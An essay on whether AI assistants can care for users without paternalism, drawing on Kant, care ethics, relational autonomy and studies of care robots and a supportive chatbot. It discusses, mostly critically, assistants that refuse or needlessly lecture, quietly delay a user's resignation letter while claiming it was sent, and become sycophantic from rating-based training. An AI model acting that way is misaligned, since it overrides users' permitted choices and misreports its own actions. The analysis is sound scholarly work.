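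The objection doesn't apply to every case. Pupils are at school to learn, so a teacher who gives hints is serving that purpose. It also isn't paternalistic for a hospital to require endoscopists to work without AI on some days, as airlines require pilots to keep up their skills, because the rule protects patients. The objection does apply when adults want something done for their own purposes, since they are entitled to let a skill go. The programmer who never wants to see that library again has no reason to learn it, and an assistant that insists on teaching her is a nuisance.

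Giving people instant, complete answers shapes them, as withholding answers does, so no design is neutral and developers have reason to worry about what they offer. But giving someone what he asked for is still different from withholding it for his own good.

Consent is a better answer. In one of Liu and Ishfaq's situations, participants designed their own course for handling difficult emotions, aiming to need the chatbot less over time. If a woman has set up such a course and asks for an answer, an assistant that gives her a hint instead is following her programme over her present wish. By Meyers's distinction, this can still respect her, because the programme is also hers. But she must be able to cancel it, and a helper can't easily tell weakness from a change of mind. For example, an assistant that had held Sharon to her training schedule would have treated her growing dislike of competition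 as a lapse.

The participant who suggested that the chatbot stop responding was speaking about herself. If the chatbot did this to everyone, it would turn away a person who asks the same question for a fifth night because that night is the worst. Some people would also learn that they are wrong to ask, as Janet learned from her doctor to doubt what she knew about her own body.

Developers have the strongest reason to hold back help when it could weaken someone's ability to govern their own life, since a person who loses that ability can't properly decide whether to do without it. But this is also where developers are least able to tell who needs the practice. A man who asks for a finished letter to his brother may have lost the habit of finding his own words, or he may have thought about his brother for years and want help only because he has a bad wrist. The assistant could ask him once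 whether he wants a draft or would rather work it out together, and then do what he says. That leaves the decision with him. It would have suited Sharon, but Martin would probably have asked for the draft every time.

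## Can an AI assistant's care answer the Kantian charge?

An assistant that asks a man whether he wants a finished letter or help writing his own leaves the decision to him. Care ethicists and relational theorists hope for more, but the carers in their examples are people who can listen, notice whether their help is welcome, and are accountable for what they do. They have also known the person they care for for years, and the two trust each other.

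In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues ask what would make a relationship between a user and an assistant appropriate. A preprint of the paper, *Beyond Interaction*, starts from four values of good human relationships (benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care) and uses them to identify risks, such as an assistant exploiting a user's emotional dependence or limiting her chances to develop. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes the same approach but concedes in a footnote that people and assistants may be unable to share some features of human relationships, so some of the analogies may fail. Respectful care may depend on one of those features.

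### Attention and acceptance

An assistant can attend to someone in the plain sense that it takes in everything she writes, doesn't get tired and doesn't turn the conversation to itself. In *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024) deny that this amounts to responding to her as a person. They argue that a machine matches her words with its training data and with what other users have preferred, and that its advice extrapolates from a profile rather than resting on a judgement of her character.

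A good doctor recognises grief partly because she has seen it in other patients, so there is nothing wrong with an assistant learning from other people's cases. But it would be wrong to stop there. An assistant trained on many such cases may treat a bereaved woman's resignation letter as one more rash decision after a death. If it drops its worry when she mentions that she has been planning to leave since January, it is responding to her own circumstances.

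Noddings requires more than this, because her carer feels what the other person feels. Reinecke, Earp and three co-authors assume in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025) that AI systems will not become sentient in the foreseeable future. If so, no assistant can be engrossed in Noddings's sense. That is not always a loss, since the daughter who hides her father's cigarettes may do so because she feels his fear so keenly. Kempt and colleagues describe a young pregnant woman who lives in a very conservative community and is inclined to have an abortion. She can't talk to her family or most of her friends, because she expects them to reject her. A chatbot could tell her about clinics, help with her finances and give her room to work out what she wants. It could help partly because, unlike her family, it has nothing to lose by her decision. But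 a developer could also train it to repeat the neighbours' opinions.

Users thank and rate AI assistants all the time, but a trial of a feeding robot suggests caution in concluding that an assistant easily meets Kittay's requirement that people take up care as care. Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026), in *Relational autonomy with robots*, observed nine patients with severely limited movement at a Barcelona hospital for geriatric and palliative care. Each ate a snack with the robot on five days. Three worked it with a button, three by looking at it and opening their mouths, and for the other three it also spoke. No patient coughed, vomited or inhaled food, and in interviews the patients rated the robot very highly for autonomy and wellbeing.

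Yet the patients had decided very little. They couldn't choose the snack, because custard ran off the spoon, and the first patients had to eat skimmed yogurt. An engineer usually spent about twenty minutes adjusting the arm in a shared room, sometimes with more than seven people watching. The patient then needed at least ten minutes to eat between half and three quarters of a pot. One patient told the interviewer that they didn't like the robot, then that it was good, and then that there was nothing to dislike.

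In *A magmatic robot that makes things happen*, a conference paper on the same trial, Vallès-Peris and colleagues ask why patients were so enthusiastic about a device that clearly didn't do its job. They answer that the patients trusted the whole network of people and equipment that looked after them, which the robot had joined. They call the robot's ability to work with many people and settings its "heteronomy capacity". A simpler explanation is that the trial brought company. A hospital director came to greet one patient who usually spent the day alone. The study had no comparison group, and two of its authors helped to design the robot, so it can't show which explanation is right. On either explanation, the patients' acceptance was real but is weak evidence of how well the robot cared for them.

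Companies can also produce acceptance unintentionally if they train assistants on what users rate highly, because users may prefer potentially disempowering conversations, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues found. Noddings's carer watches the other person's response to correct herself. An assistant trained on ratings also adjusts to the response, but this may only make the assistant more pleasing.

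### Knowledge, trust and answerability

Specker Sullivan and Niker allow a person to act on another's unspoken wishes only if the two have a history together, most of it face to face. An assistant with a memory could store more of what a user has written over five years than her sister could remember. But it knows only what she typed, and she may have typed mostly when something was wrong. Susan the oncologist knew Brad in a similarly limited way, mainly as a patient.

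It also matters how a carer learns about the person they care for. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, consulted 23 people at a Swiss nursing home about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. They spoke to five residents, eight care staff, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Participants wanted the robot to make small talk that suited each resident. One bystander, though, was willing for it to use what she told it in conversation, but not information somebody else had given it, such as where she lived.

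A friend's knowledge usually meets her condition, because people choose what to tell their friends. An assistant can meet it too if it learns from the conversation and lets the user see and delete what it has kept, but not if it has searched their email without asking. Some of what carers know is harder for an assistant to acquire. One therapist said staff try at least twice to motivate a reluctant resident, then judge whether two more sentences might help. The therapist thought it would be sensational if a robot could do that, but doubted it would recognise the nuances.

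Mutual trust is a bigger obstacle. A user can trust an assistant, but it is hard to say what it would mean for the assistant to trust her, since she can't let it down. Reinecke and Earp point out that people in caring relationships expect each side to meet the other's needs, whereas most current theories hold that AI systems have no needs. But *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) argues that the right norms for an AI system depend on the role it is meant to fill. A client relies on her lawyer far more than her lawyer relies on her, and the lawyer can still respect her. One-sided trust is therefore enough for respectful help, but it doesn't supply the mutual vulnerability that, for Tsai, helps to justify interference between intimates.

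When a father finds his cigarettes gone, he has the standing, in Darwall's terms, to demand an explanation from his daughter. An AI assistant can produce an apology and change its behaviour, but Kempt and colleagues argue that people can't blame a machine for its mistakes. They give this as one reason why a machine can contribute only so much to anyone's relational autonomy.

The developer is the obvious candidate to answer in the assistant's place. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats the user, the assistant and the developer as a triad, and argues that developers plausibly have the duties of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who must put another person's interests first. It derives standards for assistants from the four duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. In the case of the resignation letter, candour would presumably forbid the assistant to tell the woman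 it had sent the letter when it was holding it back. Loyalty would forbid it to prolong the conversation for the company's profit.

These duties are needed because the developer has its own interests. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation also has a conflict of interest, but her patient can ask for a second opinion or complain to a body that can stop her practising. If the user of an assistant can only press a feedback button, the developer isn't answerable to her in Darwall's sense.

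### Enough to help, too little to overrule

The Kantian charge condemns taking over someone's decision, and the best case for assistants starts from this point. A helper who explains, asks, drafts and stops when told to doesn't need to be vulnerable or to have known the user for years. Such a helper needs to listen, tell the truth and take no for an answer, and an assistant can behave in these ways. A critic can reply that looking after someone involves more than carrying out instructions. An assistant that looks after a user has to choose which worries to raise. The developer's idea of a good life affects that choice, but the user can't question the developer as she could question a friend.

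Both points seem right, but they concern different acts. An assistant lacks feeling, shared history and vulnerability. This hardly counts against its offering help that a user can refuse, but it counts heavily against its acting without her consent, because all three make such acts more forgivable in a wife or an old friend.

The people at the nursing home took a similar view. All the groups agreed that the robot has to accept a resident's refusal of therapy, even though the therapy would be good for the resident. A relative said of the robot, "It should motivate but not decide." Everybody except the residents wanted it to try persuasion first. The groups disagreed about residents who wanted to walk back from therapy alone. Care staff worried about those who can't judge the danger, and one said that in such cases safety comes first. Only five residents took part, and missing a therapy session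 is a fairly mild harm, so the study can't show how far older people would want a robot to defer to them if their lives were at risk.

### A system built to care

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, tried to build respectful care into a chatbot. They call their aim "support without dependency". The chatbot should comfort people without encouraging them to rely on it, pressing them through fear or guilt, or ignoring limits they have set. The system works like this:

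1. It keeps a short record of the user's goals, boundaries, preferences, commitments, stresses and vulnerability. In one example, a student wants to finish her coursework without burning out and has ruled out working all night. Her vulnerability is 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. She now writes that perhaps she should stay up all night to catch up.
2. A small neural network predicts her vulnerability from the record. Manir and Oates call the result, *m*, the care signal.
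3. A language model writes five replies. Four use fixed settings. For the fifth, *m* controls the "temperature", which determines how freely the model varies its wording. It falls from 0.90 when *m* is 0 to 0.50 when *m* is 1, so more vulnerable users get more predictable wording.
4. Four other small models score each reply from 1 to 5 for autonomy support (*A*), dependency risk (*D*), coercion risk (*C*) and supportiveness (*S*).
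5. The system sends the reply with the highest "autonomy-preserving utility", *U* = *A* − *D* − 1.25*C* + 0.35*S*.

The decision rule also excludes replies above a risk limit, which varies with *m*.

To test the system, Manir and Oates generated 2,000 artificial conversations from templates covering six situations: users who keep asking for reassurance, overprotection, manipulation presented as care, pressure through fear or guilt, support for independent decisions, and consistency with boundaries the user has already stated. They compared four versions of the system on 200 conversations kept out of training.

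| Version | Autonomy support | Dependency risk | Coercion risk | Supportiveness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example replies | 3.791 | 2.327 | 2.053 | 3.615 | 0.162 |
| Care-conditioned reply alone | 3.760 | 2.396 | 2.224 | 3.615 | −0.150 |
| Trained on pairs of better and worse replies | 3.793 | 2.299 | 1.931 | 3.608 | 0.342 |
| Best of the five replies | 3.811 | 2.301 | 1.891 | 3.615 | 0.412 |

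The full system scores 0.25 higher than the first version, and about four fifths of that gain comes from lower coercion scores. The autonomy score rises by only 0.02 on a five-point scale. The care signal made the replies worse when used alone. Manir and Oates argue that it still contributes useful candidates, because the utility of the best reply falls to 0.025 without the care-conditioned reply. But that reply was the best in only 34 of the 200 conversations, so utility in those 34 would have to drop by more than two points on average to explain the fall, which is hard to believe.

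A more basic weakness is that the same four models choose the winning reply and then grade it. The only human check was one person who rated 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system in 14 of them, not much better than chance. Manir and Oates themselves call this result directional. They also tried ten real emotional-support conversations, but only with the first version.

"Autonomy-preserving utility" measures how four models rate the wording of a single reply. No user decides anything in the benchmark. A chatbot could score well by telling the bereaved woman that the choice is hers, even if it then failed to send her letter.

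The formula also lets other merits outweigh coercion. A reply that scores one point worse for coercion can still score higher overall if it scores more than 1.25 points better for autonomy support. Groll would object, as he did to Bob's doctor, that a refusal isn't something to weigh. The student's rule against all-nighters is closer to what Groll wants because she made it herself, whereas the 0.72 is somebody else's estimate of her, but the formula gives her rule no special force.

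### Verdicts on the resignation letter

None of the philosophers in the table wrote about the resignation letter, so these verdicts are inferences from their views.

| View | Comply | Voice a worry once, then comply | Ask questions first | Quietly delay or soften | Refuse openly | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian charge (Shiffrin) | Fine | Fine | Fine, if she needn't answer | Wrong | Suspect | The job is hers to give up, whoever knows better |
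| Kant | Permitted | Best | Permitted | Wrong | Permitted, unless she has a right to the service | Help must follow her idea of happiness, but helpers may decline |
| Darwall | Permitted | Best | Permitted until she objects | Wrong | Doubtful | Advice respects her authority, and her demand then settles the matter |
| Noddings | Poor, if it ignores her state | Good | Best | Wrong | Permitted, if the conversation continues | Care starts by receiving what she is going through |
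| Kittay | Good, if it serves her flourishing | Good | Good, if she welcomes it | Not care | Not yet care | She can't take up help that the helper hides from her |
| Procedural accounts | Permitted, unless grief distorts her thinking | Good | Best | Wrong | Perhaps briefly, if the distortion is clear | Questions help her reflect, and deception prevents it |
| Weak substantive accounts | Good | Good, if tactful | Good, if it isn't a test | Wrong | Harmful | Her trust in herself depends on how others treat her |
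| Strong substantive accounts | Depends on her reasons | Good | Best | Not clearly excluded | Depends on her reasons | An oppressive norm may lie behind the choice |
| Maternalism | Permitted | Good | Best | Wrong for this assistant | Doubtful | Only someone who knows her well, and whom she trusts, may act on a guess |

On strong substantive accounts, it matters whether she is resigning because she hates the job or because she believes that a daughter's place is at home with her widowed father. In the second case, Stoljar's 2000 account may imply that her decision isn't autonomous. An assistant would have to ask about her reasons before it could apply the account.

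On almost every view, it is wrong for the assistant to delay the letter without telling her, but a delay is harmless enough if the assistant asks her first. It could say that the letter is ready, that she may not be able to take it back, and that it can send it now or at nine in the morning. If she says now, the assistant sends the letter. She has to write one more message, but she is reminded of a fact she may have overlooked. This is also acceptable on the views on which the assistant should ask questions, provided that it asks only once.

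They differ most over open refusal. Kant lets helpers decline requests they think unwise, but a woman who pays for an assistant to send her email may have a right to the service. Refusal also matters more to someone who depends on the assistant, such as a blind user who does all her correspondence through it.

### Is the charge only moved?

Suppose a developer follows the best of this advice, so that its assistant hides nothing and does what the user finally asks. A critic can still argue that the Kantian charge has moved:

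1. Respectful care is care that the person accepts, in a decision that is really hers.
2. So somebody has to judge whether she accepts the care and whether she is competent to decide, and somebody has to be allowed to act on the answers.
3. Those judgements can go against what she says.
4. When they do, another person's judgement takes the place of hers, as it did in the original charge.

Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, give some support to this argument. They argue that AI's main effect in sensitive kinds of care is to change who speaks, who decides and who bears responsibility. They draw partly on their research into advance care planning, in which people record their wishes for a time when they can no longer decide. Participants considered prototype agents that would represent them, and asked whether the agent would make their own decision or the right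 decision. They were wary of agents that seemed to reinterpret or improve on what they had said.

In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), Jang, Carrington and Begel raise a similar concern, based on 90 papers on technology for disabled people. They want designers to ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?" On their account, people are dependent when others impose the terms, even if they use a device on their own. So a considerate assistant could still leave its user dependent if its developer determines when her decisions count.

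The judgement about acceptance is the easiest of the three to defend. The patients in Barcelona show that a yes can be hard to interpret, but a no is usually clear. So an assistant can stop whenever the user refuses, without looking for a hidden wish behind the refusal, and treat her thanks as only weak evidence that it is helping. Nobody's judgement then overrules hers. If the developer concludes that a service she likes is bad for her, it can tell her so and let her decide whether to keep using it. This reply works less well for people who can't say no. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* notes that, on a relational account, others can still consider preferences that a person with dementia is unable to communicate, but leaves open whether robots can give that kind of support.

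Competence is harder, because somebody has to notice when a user is confused or in danger. The best answer is to limit what that judgement can affect. The assistant can start by presuming that the user is competent, as the Mental Capacity Act does, and let signs of distress change how it talks to her but not who decides. It might use shorter sentences and check that she has understood what can't be undone. Manir and Oates's care signal partly works this way, since it affects only how the chatbot replies. The answer would be stronger if users could see and dispute the estimate. Christman's warning about Irina still applies, because a woman whose assistant becomes slow and gentle whenever she mentions her mother may start to wonder whether she is fit to decide.

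The charge still applies in a small number of cases, such as when a man in a manic episode tells his assistant to give away his savings before dawn. If the assistant complies because the decision is his, it has probably failed him, and if it doesn't, it has acted on a judgement that he rejects. Relational theorists can't avoid this dilemma, but neither can Kantians, who already had to decide who falls under Kant's exception for the insane.

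The question of who may act on these judgements is the most serious of the three for assistants. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* discusses ROB-IN, a home-care robot, and concludes that such robots shouldn't act paternalistically without human supervision, though they might take part in paternalistic acts that humans have justified by their own standards. The staff at the Swiss nursing home similarly wanted their robot to accept a resident's refusal and then report it, so that a therapist could step in. The robot could put autonomy before care partly because staff could still put care first. Zhong and Schmiedel see this as a fair compromise, and it may be, but a resident who says no to the robot and then finds a therapist at her door may feel that her refusal counted for little. They also recommend that the robot ask for a resident's consent before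 telling staff that she is unwell, and the same rule would make sense for refusals.

The woman with the resignation letter has no nurse nearby who could step in. If her assistant alerted her sister, it would disclose a private decision, and if it alerted the developer, it would disclose that decision to a company. The best reply is to let her choose in advance, as in supported decision-making, whom the assistant may contact and when, and to let her change her mind later. Anyone who then stepped in would do so because she had asked them to.

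For users who have named nobody, the developer's rules decide. Sim and Choo recommend that designers make it clear who is responsible when AI has influenced a decision, and the fiduciary's duty of candour supports this. A developer could publish its rules, tell users whenever a rule has changed what the assistant did, and employ people with the power to put things right. The resident can at least argue with the therapist at her door, but a user can't argue with a rule unless the company gives her someone to argue with.
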